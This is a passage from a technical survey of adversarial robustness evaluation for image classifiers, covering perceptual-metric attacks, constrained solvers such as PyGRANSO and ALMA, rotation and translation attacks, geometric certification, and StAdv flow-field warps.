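In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) train a network whose output provably never moves further than its input does in L2. Changing one image by δ therefore changes its distance to any other image by at most ‖δ‖₂. They train the network to imitate DreamSim, a recent perceptual metric that combines three large image encoders. On a test set called NIGHTS, DreamSim matched 96.2% of human choices without an attack, 46.3% under an attack of L2 radius 0.5, and 0.9% at radius 2. LipSim matched 85.6% without an attack and 72.2% at radius 2.

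The guarantee is much weaker than these results. A variant that agreed with 82.9% of choices without an attack had certified agreement of 66.4% at an L2 radius of 0.14 and 23.5% at 0.42. Using such a metric to bound attacks on classifiers would also correct only one of the two errors. Its ball of radius ε contains the whole L2 ball of radius ε, so it can't exclude tiny changes. But the guarantee doesn't exclude visible changes, since a metric that gave every pair of images a distance of zero would also satisfy it.

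Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) obtained better results in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* by adversarially training existing image encoders, including CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. The table shows percentage agreement with human choices on NIGHTS, with and without an L∞ attack of radius 4/255.

| Metric | No attack | Under attack |
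|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 |
| LipSim, most robust variant | 85.1 | 32.8 |
| CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 |
| Adversarially trained CLIP | 92.3 | 81.9 |

Adversarial training usually lowers a classifier's accuracy on unperturbed inputs, but here it improved agreement with human judgments even without an attack. More attack iterations barely changed the results, and a gradient-free search did not find more failures. On BAPPS, the older dataset that R-LPIPS was trained on, the same encoder kept only 26.8% under attack, so these metrics are far from secure.

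*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) builds a perceptual distance from several layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, scaling the layers so that none dominates. It uses the distance to guide changes made through an image generator, in order to explain a classifier's decisions. Bounding an attack with such a distance would still require a new visibility study to set the radius and a search at least as thorough as the Lagrangian one.

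## General constrained solvers for perceptual and other distances

Perceptual PGD uses a projection written specifically for LPIPS, and the Lagrangian attack uses a schedule of penalty weights that is also specific to LPIPS. With a general constrained solver, the attacker supplies the loss and the distance as functions, and the solver balances the two. The main example is PyGRANSO, which *NCVX* introduced in 2021 as a PyTorch version of an older MATLAB solver.

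### The distance as a constraint

PyGRANSO handles problems of the form

minimize f(x′) subject to cᵢ(x′) ≤ 0 for every i

For an LPIPS attack, f is the negated loss, and the constraint function is c(x′) = d(x, x′) − ε. The user gives the dimensions of x′ and writes code to compute f and c, and PyTorch computes the gradients. The example in *NCVX* takes fewer than ten lines, excluding the code for the classifier and the distance. It omits the limits on pixel values, which an evaluator would have to add.

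Many constrained solvers require gradients that change smoothly, which rules out ReLU networks. PyGRANSO only requires the objective f and the constraint c to be differentiable almost everywhere, so it can handle LPIPS and nearly every other distance in this literature.

### Weighing loss against violation

The solver combines the objective and the constraints in one function:

φ(x′) = μ·f(x′) + Σᵢ max(cᵢ(x′), 0)

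The sum is the total constraint violation. The weight μ multiplies the objective, so lowering μ has the same effect as raising the penalty weight on violations, 1/μ.

1. Find the best step for the current μ, using linear approximations of f and c plus a quadratic term that discourages long steps.
2. Predict how much this step would reduce the violation. If the reduction is large enough, keep the step.
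3. Otherwise, find the step that would be best if only the violation mattered. Lower μ until the proposed step achieves a set fraction of that step's reduction.
4. Choose how far to move along the step with a line search on φ.

Suppose the image is 0.2 beyond the radius, and moving outwards raises the loss by 3 per unit of distance. With a quadratic term of t²/2, the solver minimizes −3μt + max(0.2 + t, 0) + t²/2, where t is the change in distance. The best step is t = 2 at μ = 1 and t = 0.5 at μ = 0.5, both of which move the image further out. At μ = 0.25 it is t = −0.2, which returns the image to the boundary. The Lagrangian attack would also need a penalty weight above 3 here, but it raises the weight only after a full round of steps, whereas PyGRANSO lowers μ before it takes a step.

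The weight μ never goes back up, so bad scaling can still cause trouble. If the objective is small compared with the violation, the solver mostly reduces the violation and hardly improves the objective. If the loss is very large, the image can stay outside the set for many steps. Liang and colleagues deal with the second problem by clipping the margin loss at 0.01, since any positive margin means success, and cross-entropy at the logarithm of the number of classes, about 4.6 for 100 classes. Above the cap the loss is flat, so the solver only has to bring the image back into the set. The attack therefore looks for any allowed image that the classifier gets wrong, not the one with the highest loss, and this is enough for measuring accuracy.

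### Folding many constraints into one

A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, each with a lower and an upper limit. The subproblem that gives the solver its step has one unknown per constraint, so more than 300,000 limits would make every step very slow. Constraint folding replaces them with a single constraint:

‖max(−x′, 0)‖₂² + ‖max(x′ − 1, 0)‖₂² ≤ 0, with the square root taken of the left side

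The left side is the Euclidean length of the list of violations, so it is zero only if every pixel is within range. For example, pixel values of 1.03, −0.04 and 0.5 have violations of 0.03, 0.04 and 0, which fold into a single violation of 0.05. An LPIPS attack then has two constraints, one for the distance and one for the pixel range.

The folded constraint has a kink where the violation reaches zero, which would be a problem for solvers that need smooth functions, but for PyGRANSO the speed-up is worth it. In 2022, Liang and colleagues tested folding on a CIFAR-10 image with an L∞ limit, which they rewrote as separate limits on each pixel's change. The solver finished within the ten minutes allowed with folding but ran out of time without it. This test used a single image, but their 2023 paper shows a similar speed-up for an L2 attack.

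### When the search may stop

Most attacks stop after a fixed number of iterations. PyGRANSO can stop earlier if the total violation is below a tolerance and the image is close to a stationary point of φ.

For the second test, PyGRANSO collects gradients from recent iterations and looks for the weighted combination closest to zero. Checking the length of a single gradient isn't enough, because gradients need not shrink near a kink. For example, |t| has its minimum at 0, but its slope is −1 just to the left and 1 just to the right. Equal weights on these two slopes give zero, which correctly indicates a minimum.

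The tests help interpret a failed attack. If the solver reached its iteration limit without passing them, more iterations might help. If it passed them but the classifier still labels the input correctly, the solver has probably stopped at a poor local solution, and a new starting point is more likely to help.

Liang and colleagues set both tolerances to 0.01. This allows an LPIPS distance of up to 0.51 when ε = 0.5. The same tolerance is much looser for an L∞ radius of 0.03, because a pixel could exceed the radius by a third. An evaluator who wants strictly valid images should use a smaller tolerance or correct the final image and test it again.

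### Results on the LPIPS ball

Liang and colleagues compared the solver with the two perceptual attacks, using all 5,000 ImageNet-100 validation images and a radius of 0.5. The target was the classifier that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained with AlexNet-bounded attacks. The table gives percentages of all 5,000 images.

| Attack | Valid successes, cross-entropy | Outside the set, cross-entropy | Valid successes, margin | Outside the set, margin |
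|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual PGD | 25.5 | 5.44 | 38.5 | 0.00 |
| Lagrangian attack | 80.5 | 0.00 | 97.0 | 0.00 |
| PyGRANSO with folding | 93.6 | 0.62 | 100 | 0.00 |

PyGRANSO did best with both losses, but its lead over Perceptual PGD is misleading. The classifier gets 25% of these images wrong without any attack, and the 100% in the table is possible only if those images count as successes. Perceptual PGD's 25.5% therefore includes few new errors. Perceptual PGD did far worse here than in its original paper, so the rerun probably used poor settings. The Lagrangian attack performed about as well as it had originally, which makes it a fairer baseline. PyGRANSO beat it by three percentage points with the margin loss.

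On Lp balls, the solver roughly matched APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, when both used the margin loss. With cross-entropy, it matched APGD on L2 balls but did much worse on L1 and L∞ balls. At an L∞ radius of 0.03, it lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 90.8% to 88.7%, while APGD lowered it to 69.4%. Liang and colleagues attribute this to cross-entropy gradients that grow during the search while the constraint violation does not. Their 2022 version, also using cross-entropy, had lowered the same network's accuracy to 73.6%. The later version clipped this loss at 2.3 instead of 10, among other changes, so the 2022 paper's claim that the method needs little or no tuning looks too strong.

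Counting the solver's successful attacks along with APGD's lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points on the L2 and L∞ tests. The solver is mainly useful for distances that APGD cannot handle.

The solver is also slow. Liang and colleagues report that it took about ten times as long as APGD on Lp balls, using an A100 GPU. They give no running times for LPIPS, but their LPIPS tests used up to 800 iterations per image, with ten random starts of 40 iterations followed by up to 400 iterations from the best start. Each iteration needs at least one forward and one backward pass through both the classifier and AlexNet. Liang and colleagues recommend the solver for evaluation rather than training.

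### A multiplier that changes during the attack

Rony and colleagues reverse the roles of loss and distance. Their attack, ALMA, looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier err:

minimize d(x, x′) subject to h(x′) < 0

Here h is the correct label's score minus the highest wrong score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Because of the division, multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change h.

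With a fixed penalty, a wrong weight means starting the attack again, and Carlini and Wagner's binary search can mean nine complete attacks. An augmented Lagrangian method adjusts the weight as it goes. ALMA minimizes d(x, x′) + P(h), where

P(h) = λh + λρh² + ρ²h³/6 if h ≥ 0

P(h) = λh/(1 − ρh) if h < 0

The multiplier λ is the slope of P at h = 0, and ρ controls how quickly that slope changes on either side. After every iteration, ALMA moves λ towards the slope at the current image:

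λ ← α·λ + (1 − α)·P′(h)

With λ = ρ = 1 and α = 0.9, if the classifier is still right and h = 0.5, the slope is 2.125 and λ rises to about 1.11. If the attack has succeeded and h = −0.5, the slope is about 0.44 and λ falls to about 0.94, so reducing the distance matters more in the next step. At h = 0, λ does not change. Every ten iterations, ALMA also raises ρ by 20% if it has found no misclassified image and h has stopped improving.

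The averaging prevents λ from jumping. On one MNIST image, the final L2 change was 2.13 without averaging and 1.71 with it.

The same scheme works for several distances. The only setting that changes between them is how far the first step should go, for instance 0.001 for LPIPS.

### Results for LPIPS, colour difference and SSIM

Rony and colleagues ran ALMA on 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For comparison, they used LPIPS as the distance in a Carlini-Wagner attack and ran the Lagrangian attack inside a binary search over the radius. The table gives the median LPIPS distance at which each attack succeeded, in hundredths. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

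| Network | Carlini-Wagner | Lagrangian attack | ALMA, 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.32 | 4.81 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained | 0.50 | 5.06 | 1.01 |
| CIFAR-10, L2-trained | 0.64 | 6.42 | 1.82 |
| ImageNet, standard | 2.39 | 5.02 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, L2-trained | 2.22 | 6.83 | 2.90 |
| ImageNet, L∞-trained | 1.68 | 5.66 | 2.11 |

ALMA beat the Lagrangian attack on every network with a similar number of passes. But on all four adversarially trained networks, the older penalty method found smaller changes than ALMA, by almost a factor of three in one case. It needed roughly seven to eight times as many passes there. ALMA is therefore more efficient, but its radii for robust networks can be far too large.

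CIEDE2000 is a formula for how different two colours look to people. ALMA found smaller colour changes than the Carlini-Wagner version on all six networks, with a typical median of 0.78 against 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.63 against 1.39 on ImageNet. PerC-AL, an earlier attack designed for this distance, needed 2.72 on CIFAR-10 and 3.42 on ImageNet. Rony and colleagues found errors in its CIEDE2000 code that produced wrong distances and gradients, so its poor results may not reflect the quality of its search method.

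SSIM measures structural similarity and equals 1 for identical images, so ALMA minimizes 1 − SSIM. With 1,000 iterations, the median distances were at most 0.00028. With 100 iterations they were two to nine times as large, so 100 iterations were too few. No other gradient-based attack was available to check whether 1,000 were enough.

### Constrained attacks from 2025 and 2026

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) also uses an augmented Lagrangian, with a separate penalty parameter for each constraint. It searches for a single perturbation that works across a set of images. An image that is still classified correctly under this shared perturbation may be vulnerable to one optimized for that image alone, so the method is poorly suited to measuring robust accuracy.

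*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) adds to existing attacks a dual variable that tracks an L1 limit. Each step combines the original attack's direction with a correction from this variable. The method still projects onto the allowed set and onto the L1 ball, so it doesn't remove the difficulty with LPIPS. For Lp norms with p > 1, *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) offers an alternative to a general solver, an adaptive Frank-Wolfe attack that keeps pixel values in range.

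### Highest loss or smallest radius

A minimum-radius attack gives a distance for each image, whereas an attack at a fixed radius shows only whether the attack succeeds. The accuracy under attack at any radius ε is the share of images with a distance above ε, so one run of a minimum-radius attack covers every radius.

The fixed-radius test can hide a weak optimizer if the radius is large. At ε = 0.5, the Lagrangian attack has a 97% success rate, close to PyGRANSO's 100%. But when Liang and colleagues used PyGRANSO to minimize the LPIPS distance for 85 ImageNet-100 images on the same classifier, every distance it found was far below 0.5. An attack can therefore find errors much farther away than the nearest ones and still succeed at that radius. ALMA's results imply that at an LPIPS radius of 0.03, the Lagrangian attack would fail on more than half of the images for each of the six networks,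 while ALMA would succeed on more than half.

Liang and colleagues conclude that a radius of 0.5 is unreasonably large. Their distances show that this classifier is weak at 0.5, but whether the radius is reasonable depends on how visible the changes are, which they did not test.

They also argue that the minimum radius is the more reliable measure, because it is a single number even if many images attain it. That is true of the exact minimum, but a weak optimizer returns too large a distance. On 88 CIFAR-10 images, FAB, a standard minimum-radius attack, found a median L1 distance of 10.5, while PyGRANSO found 7.3. The minimum-radius search also takes longer, with a limit of 4,000 iterations on CIFAR-10 instead of 400.

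The minimum-radius search and the fixed-radius attack can be used to check each other. Liang and colleagues did this on 60 CIFAR-10 images with the L1.5 norm, for which they had no competing attack. They first searched for the minimum radius for each image, then ran the fixed-radius attack at 80% and 120% of the radius they found. At 80%, the attack fooled the classifier on one image, so the radius found for that image was at least 25% larger than the true minimum. At 120%, it failed on about eight images, even though the first search had already found a misclassified image within that radius for each of them.

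## Gradient steps and grid search for rotations and translations

To keep rotations and translations inside the allowed set, the attacker only has to clip an angle and two shifts to their intervals. Gradient ascent still found fewer errors than ten random guesses in every comparison published by the group that first studied the problem in detail.

### An angle and two shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotate an image by an angle θ around its centre, then shift it by δu pixels horizontally and δv pixels vertically. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

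u′ = u·cos θ − v·sin θ + δu

v′ = u·sin θ + v·cos θ + δv

The angle may be up to 30° in either direction. The shifts may be up to roughly 10% of the image size, or 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet. Black fills any area the moved image leaves empty.

Moved pixels rarely land on whole-number positions, so the attack computes the new values by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest original pixels. In the simplest case, a horizontal shift, a new pixel falls a fraction a of the way from original pixel i to pixel i + 1, and its value is

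(1 − a)·xᵢ + a·xᵢ₊₁

The derivative with respect to a is xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ. The chain rule combines such derivatives with the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, so one backward pass computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, δu and δv.

Engstrom and colleagues compared three searches:

1. **Gradient ascent** starts from a random angle and random shifts, then takes 200 PGD steps on the three numbers, each 0.01 times the parameter's range. It needs full access to the network to compute gradients.
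2. **Grid search** tries every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, 775 images in all. It needs only the classifier's outputs.
3. **Worst of k** draws k random combinations and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst. It also needs only outputs.

The table gives accuracy in percent for a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The augmented classifiers were trained on images randomly rotated and shifted within the same ranges as the attack.

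| Search | MNIST standard | MNIST augmented | CIFAR-10 standard | CIFAR-10 augmented | ImageNet standard | ImageNet augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.3 | 99.5 | 92.6 | 90.0 | 76.0 | 66.0 |
| One random draw | 94.2 | 99.4 | 60.9 | 90.9 | 63.4 | 68.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 79.8 | 98.8 | 62.7 | 85.9 | 63.1 | 66.1 |
| Worst of 10 | 73.3 | 98.3 | 20.1 | 79.9 | 47.8 | 50.6 |
| Grid search | 26.0 | 95.8 | 2.8 | 58.9 | 31.4 | 32.9 |

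On the standard CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy is 62.7% under gradient ascent and 2.8% under grid search, so about 60 points of the apparent robustness came from weak search. The two attacks take similar amounts of computation, since 200 gradient steps take 200 forward and 200 backward passes and the grid takes at most 775 forward passes. Testing ten random combinations of rotation and translation takes ten forward passes.

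The comparison is slightly unfair to gradient ascent, which gets one starting point while worst-of-10 gets ten. But a single random draw without gradient steps does about as well as gradient ascent on the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. On the augmented ImageNet classifier, accuracy under gradient ascent is slightly higher than on unaltered images, which is impossible for true robust accuracy.

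Rotation and translation together lower accuracy more than either does alone. On the standard CIFAR-10 classifier, grid search leaves 66.2% accuracy over translations, 24.7% over rotations, and 2.8% over both combined. Rotating an image also cuts off its corners, which could explain the errors. Engstrom and colleagues therefore padded the images with black first so that nothing was lost, and trained new classifiers on the padded images. Grid search still lowered accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

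### Why the gradient is a poor guide

To find out why gradient ascent failed, Engstrom and colleagues picked a few random images from each dataset and plotted the cross-entropy loss against the angle and the horizontal shift. The surfaces had many local maxima, most of them low. The MNIST surfaces had fewer maxima but also had large flat regions where the gradient gives almost no direction. By contrast, in the L∞ balls that Mądry and colleagues studied, searches from different starting points ended at similar losses. The plots cover only a handful of images and do not measure how much the local maxima and flat regions each contribute to the failures.

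Interpolation alone can create false peaks. If three neighbouring pixels have values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, a shift that moves the sampling point from the first to the third makes the sampled value rise by 0.7 until the middle pixel, then fall by 0.5. Even a linear classifier's score therefore zigzags as the shift changes, with a possible peak at every whole-pixel position. The same classifier has no false peaks in an L∞ ball, because a linear function on a convex set has no local maximum below its highest value. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng et al., 2024) describes the same abrupt changes in slope for rotations, where they occur whenever a sampling point crosses from one cell of four pixels into the next.

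Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the local maxima are harder to escape because a spatial attack has only three parameters. An Lp attack on a CIFAR-10 image can change 3,072 pixel values, which gives it many more directions in which the loss might still rise.

The transformations that fool a classifier also form scattered patches. For 50 random ImageNet images, the angles that caused errors fell into separate stretches, with correctly classified angles in between. If such patches cover a fraction p of the allowed transformations, k random draws find at least one error with probability

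1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a fraction p = 0.2 of an image's grid points cause misclassification, ten random draws find at least one of them 89% of the time, compared with less than 10% when p = 0.01. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images are misclassified at only a few grid points, while a substantial minority are misclassified at a fifth or more. Ten draws therefore succeed on most images in the second group but fail on many in the first, where only a systematic search is reliable.

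Gradient ascent also ranks classifiers in the wrong order. On MNIST, an L∞-trained network keeps 81.2% accuracy under gradient ascent, slightly more than the standard network's 79.8%. Under grid search, the L∞-trained network drops to 1.2% and the standard one only to 26.0%. On CIFAR-10, the L∞-trained network has much lower accuracy than the standard one under gradient ascent (33.2% against 62.7%) but slightly higher accuracy under grid search (6.0% against 2.8%).

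### Is 775 points enough?

A grid can also miss errors, since a damaging rotation or translation may lie between its points. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, repeated the test with 10 horizontal shifts, 10 vertical shifts and 75 angles, or 7,500 combinations. They used nine networks, three each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The finer grid lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points on SVHN and by 1.3 to 2.5 on the other two datasets.

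These drops probably understate how many errors the coarse grid missed. If the values are evenly spaced, the two grids share only the extreme shifts, so the finer grid can miss some errors that the coarse one finds.

The check also covers only networks trained to resist these transformations, on images 32 pixels wide. On those images, five values between −3 and 3 pixels are 1.5 pixels apart. On ImageNet, five values between −24 and 24 pixels are 12 pixels apart, which leaves far more positions untested. The standard ImageNet classifier's robust accuracy could therefore be well below the measured 31.4%. The standard CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy is already down to 2.8%, so a finer grid could lower it by at most 2.8 points.

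### Training with a cheap search

Running 775 passes for every training image would take too long. Engstrom and colleagues instead drew ten random transformations of each image and trained on the one with the highest loss. This takes ten forward passes and one backward pass, compared with one of each in ordinary training, so training takes roughly six times as long.

On ImageNet, plain random augmentation raised accuracy under grid search only from 31.4% to 32.9% and lowered ordinary accuracy by ten points. Worst-of-10 training raised accuracy under grid search to 52.8%, with ordinary accuracy at 76.1%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under grid search was 69.2% with worst-of-10 training and 58.9% with random augmentation.

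Letting the classifier vote over several randomly transformed copies of each test image improved accuracy further. With both methods, accuracy under grid search rose to about 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. Voting alone doesn't always help, since it lowered the standard MNIST network's accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%.

The robustness gained from training can depend even on what fills the empty corners. In an appendix, a CIFAR-10 network trained with black corners kept 59.9% accuracy under a grid attack with black corners, but only 40.6% when the attack filled them with a mirror image of the picture. The filling is therefore part of the threat model, and figures obtained with different fillings aren't comparable.

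Gradient steps are more useful in training than in testing. Yang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with five steps of PGD on the angle and shifts (spatial PGD) and compared them with networks trained on random draws. They also tried adding a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predicted probabilities for the original and transformed images. The table gives accuracy under grid search, in percent.

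| Search during training | Without penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 58.3 | 73.5 |
| Worst of 10 | 71.2 | 77.3 |
| Spatial PGD, 5 steps | 69.7 | 78.9 |

Spatial PGD beat worst-of-10 only with the penalty, and then by less than two points. The penalty mattered more, since a network with one random draw and the penalty did better than one with worst-of-10 and no penalty. Doubling the draws from 10 to 20 added only 0.2 points to the penalized network.

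Spatial PGD was almost useless as a test on the same kind of network, leaving the unpenalized network with 89.9% accuracy, 20 points above its accuracy under grid search. Its step sizes suggest how it can still help in training. They were 0.03 for shifts and 0.3 for the angle, which matches 1% of 3 pixels and 1% of 30°. If every step has that length, five steps move an image by at most 0.15 pixels and 1.5° from its random starting point. That is too short to reach a distant error, but training on these small changes may make the network's output steadier around each starting point.

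### More parameters

Grid search quickly becomes impractical as parameters are added. Letting the attacker also rescale the image by one of 11 factors raises the number of combinations from 775 to 8,525. Adding horizontal and vertical shearing, with 11 values each, raises it to about a million. On a GPU that classifies 1,000 images per second, a full search over 10,000 test images would take about two hours with three parameters, a day with four and four months with six. A warp with a separate displacement for every pixel has far too many parameters for grid search.

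Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, spend the evaluations more selectively. Their tool, GeoRobust, builds on DIRECT, a general method for global optimization that uses no gradients:

1. Scale the parameter ranges to a unit cube and evaluate the margin at its centre, which is the unaltered image. Here the margin is the correct label's score minus the highest wrong score, so the attacker wants it low.
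2. Cut the cube into thirds along its longest sides and evaluate the centres of the new boxes.
3. Choose the boxes most likely to contain a lower margin, either because the margin at their centre is already low or because they are large and mostly unexplored.
4. Divide those boxes in the same way and repeat. GeoRobust picks more boxes per round than DIRECT does, because a GPU can evaluate them together.

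The search eventually divides every box, so it converges to the worst transformation if the margin is continuous in the parameters. With n parameters, T rounds bring the search to within K·(T + 1)^(−1/n) of the lowest margin, where K limits how fast the margin can change. Halving this bound multiplies the number of rounds by about 2 with one parameter and by about 16 with four.

Wang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with rotations up to 20°, shifts up to 22.4 pixels and scaling by up to 10%. The model's accuracy was 74% without an attack. With all four parameters free, GeoRobust and a grid search both lowered it to 46%, and a large random search lowered it to 49%. With shifts alone, GeoRobust lowered it to 57%, two points lower than the grid search did. GeoRobust's accuracy advantage over the random search was therefore small, at least with up to four parameters. It took 2.4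 to 4.5 seconds per image, depending on the number of parameters.

The tool also reports a "verified" accuracy, which is an estimate, not a proof. It estimates K as the steepest slope between evaluated points, then uses this slope to guess how far the margin could fall inside the box with the lowest margin so far. The margin may change faster than this slope between evaluated points, and the true minimum may be in another box. For 18 ImageNet classifiers, the accuracy under attack ranges from 10.6% for a ResNet-34 to 65.6% for a large version of BEiT, a type of transformer. The verified accuracies are lower, in one case 13.2% against 34.6% under attack.

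### Proving that no angle works

A certificate must also rule out errors between the points that a search evaluates. If software moves pixels only to whole-number positions, a transformation can produce only finitely many images, and a verifier can test them all, as *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) does. For an image with n pixels, the number of cases grows at most in proportion to n for shifts, n² for scaling and n³ for shearing. This exhaustive test doesn't work with bilinear interpolation, because pixel values then change continuously with the parameters.

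Another approach is to bound the value of each pixel over a range of angles and pass the bounds to a network verifier. A fixed minimum and maximum per pixel are easy to compute but loose, because they ignore that one angle determines all the pixels at once. A method called DeepG keeps this connection by bounding each pixel between two straight lines, both functions of the angle. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how it finds the lower line, and the upper one works the same way:

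1. Compute the pixel's value at sampled angles and fit a line that lies below all the samples, as close to them as possible on average.
2. Find a number L that limits how fast the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change per degree.
3. Divide the range of angles, of width w, into N equal pieces and measure the gap at each midpoint. Within a piece, the gap can't fall more than L·w/(2N) below its midpoint value.
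4. Shift the line down far enough to allow for the worst case.

If L is 0.5 per degree, w is 1° and N is 250, the allowance in step 3 is 0.001 in pixel value. The verifier then follows the lines through the network's layers and checks that the correct label's score stays highest.

DeepG solves the first step as a linear program for each pixel and refines the pieces one at a time. Cohen and colleagues replace both procedures with formulas that a GPU can evaluate for all pixels at once. On 100 MNIST images with rotations up to 30°, both methods certify 98%, but theirs takes 0.4 seconds per image and DeepG takes 211 seconds. The network's ordinary accuracy on these images is also 98%, so its robust accuracy is exactly 98%. On CIFAR-10 with rotations up to 10°, both certify 65%, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 74%, and their method takes 7.6 seconds per image while DeepG takes about 40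 minutes. Part of the speed-up comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on a CPU.

Splitting the range into 6° intervals instead of 1° intervals lowers the certified share on MNIST from 98% to 86%. Batten and colleagues make wider intervals usable by bounding each pixel with two line segments instead of one on each side. For a convolutional network on MNIST and rotations up to 10° in a single interval, this raised the certified share from 20% to 48%. They found no errors for the other 52% within the 30-minute limit, so those images remained undecided.

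Networks can also be trained to be easier to certify. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) built the first verifier for deterministic certificates of this kind that is fast enough to run during training. In tests by Cohen and colleagues, it certified 63% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations up to 10° on a network trained this way. On a network without such training, it certified at most 23%, while the lines certified 65%.

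When a transformation has only one parameter, certified accuracy can be close to accuracy under attack. Wang and colleagues list results for CIFAR-10 networks from TSS, an earlier method that certifies, with high probability, a classifier's vote over randomly transformed copies of an image. For rotations up to 10°, TSS certified 70.6% accuracy, and accuracy under grid search was 74.8%. The gap between the best Wasserstein certificates and attacks is much larger.

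Combined transformations are harder to certify. Batten and colleagues certify 66% of CIFAR-10 images for a rotation of up to 2° with 2% shearing, a far smaller set of transformations than Engstrom and colleagues searched. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) addresses neural networks that steer a system from camera images, where several transformations affect several objects in view.

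Covering the full range, up to 30° of rotation and 3 pixels of translation in either direction, would take many more intervals. Cohen and colleagues certify shifts of up to one pixel on MNIST with 100 boxes, each 0.2 pixels wide in both directions, in 1.34 seconds per image. If each box keeps that width and also spans 1° of rotation, the full range needs 60 × 30 × 30 = 54,000 boxes. At the same speed per box, that would take about 12 minutes per image, but adding rotation would probably make each box slower and its bounds looser.

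## Pixel warps, recolouring and multi-attack benchmarks

A warp gives every pixel its own displacement, so the attacker of a 32 × 32 image must choose 2,048 numbers, compared with three for a rotation and a shift. A grid search cannot cover that many combinations, so warp attacks use gradients. Gradient-based attacks missed most errors for rotations, and for warps there is no exhaustive search to check them against.

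### The flow field and its penalty

The best-known attack of this kind is StAdv, which Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*. For each pixel i of the new image, it chooses a flow vector (Δuᵢ, Δvᵢ) that points to the place (u, v) in the original image from which the pixel takes its value. That place usually lies between pixels, so the attack uses bilinear interpolation, as rotations do:

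x′ᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼ·(1 − |u − uⱼ|)·(1 − |v − vⱼ|)

At a point 0.25 pixels to the right of an original pixel and 0.5 pixels below it, the original pixel has a weight of 0.75·0.5 = 0.375. A weighted average of valid pixel values is always valid, so a warped image never needs clipping.

The attack minimizes

max(highest other score − target label's score, 0) + τ·R

where R measures the roughness of the flow:

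R = Σᵢ Σⱼ √((Δuᵢ − Δuⱼ)² + (Δvᵢ − Δvⱼ)²)

with j running over the pixels next to i. Moving a single pixel by one position gives R = 8, because the sum counts each of its four neighbours from both sides. Moving the whole image by five positions gives R = 0. The penalty therefore favours smooth warps but does not limit how far anything moves.

Xiao and colleagues minimize this objective with L-BFGS, which estimates curvature from recent gradients, and a line search that shortens each step until the objective falls enough. They set τ to 0.05 in the main experiments. If the target label trails by 3 and the smoothest flow that closes the gap has R = 80, the objective is 0.05·80 = 4 with that flow and 3 with the image unchanged. A perfect optimizer would then leave the image correctly classified, even though a warp that fools the network exists. At τ = 0.0005, the lowest value they tried in an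 appendix, the objective with the same flow is only 0.04.

### How strong StAdv was in 2018

StAdv fooled undefended networks on at least 98.8% of images. Against networks trained on various L∞ attacks, it succeeded on 28% to 50% of MNIST images and 30% to 49% of CIFAR-10 images. The fast gradient sign method and the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded against the same networks on at most 9% of MNIST images and 23% of CIFAR-10 images. Xiao and colleagues conclude that warps are harder to defend against, but they kept the two older attacks within the L∞ radius used in training and put no limit on StAdv.

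A later test suggests that the 2018 attack also missed many errors. Laidlaw and colleagues ran a bounded version of StAdv for 200 iterations on a CIFAR-10 network trained with L∞ PGD at the same radius of 8/255. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 4.8%, so the attack succeeded on about 94% of the images the network had classified correctly. Xiao and colleagues had reported success rates of 32% and 49% on their two PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks. The architectures differ, and the 2018 attack had the harder goal of producing a chosen wrong label rather than any wrong label. The bound cannot explain the higher success rate, because it only removes warps from the search. The difference must come from the optimizer, the penalty weight, the easier goal or the network.

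Xiao and colleagues also tried a simple defence that averages each pixel with its neighbours. It restored the correct label for 45% to 80% of the attacked images. When they included the averaging in the network under attack and ran StAdv again, the attack's success rate returned to nearly 100%.

Crowdworkers who saw an original and one of their warped images side by side for two seconds picked the warped one as more realistic 47% of the time, against the 50% expected if both looked equally realistic. This test measured realism, and an image can change visibly and still look real. In the visibility study by Laidlaw and colleagues, participants noticed bounded StAdv changes 8%, 17% and 37% of the time at radii of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1.

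### Adding a hard bound

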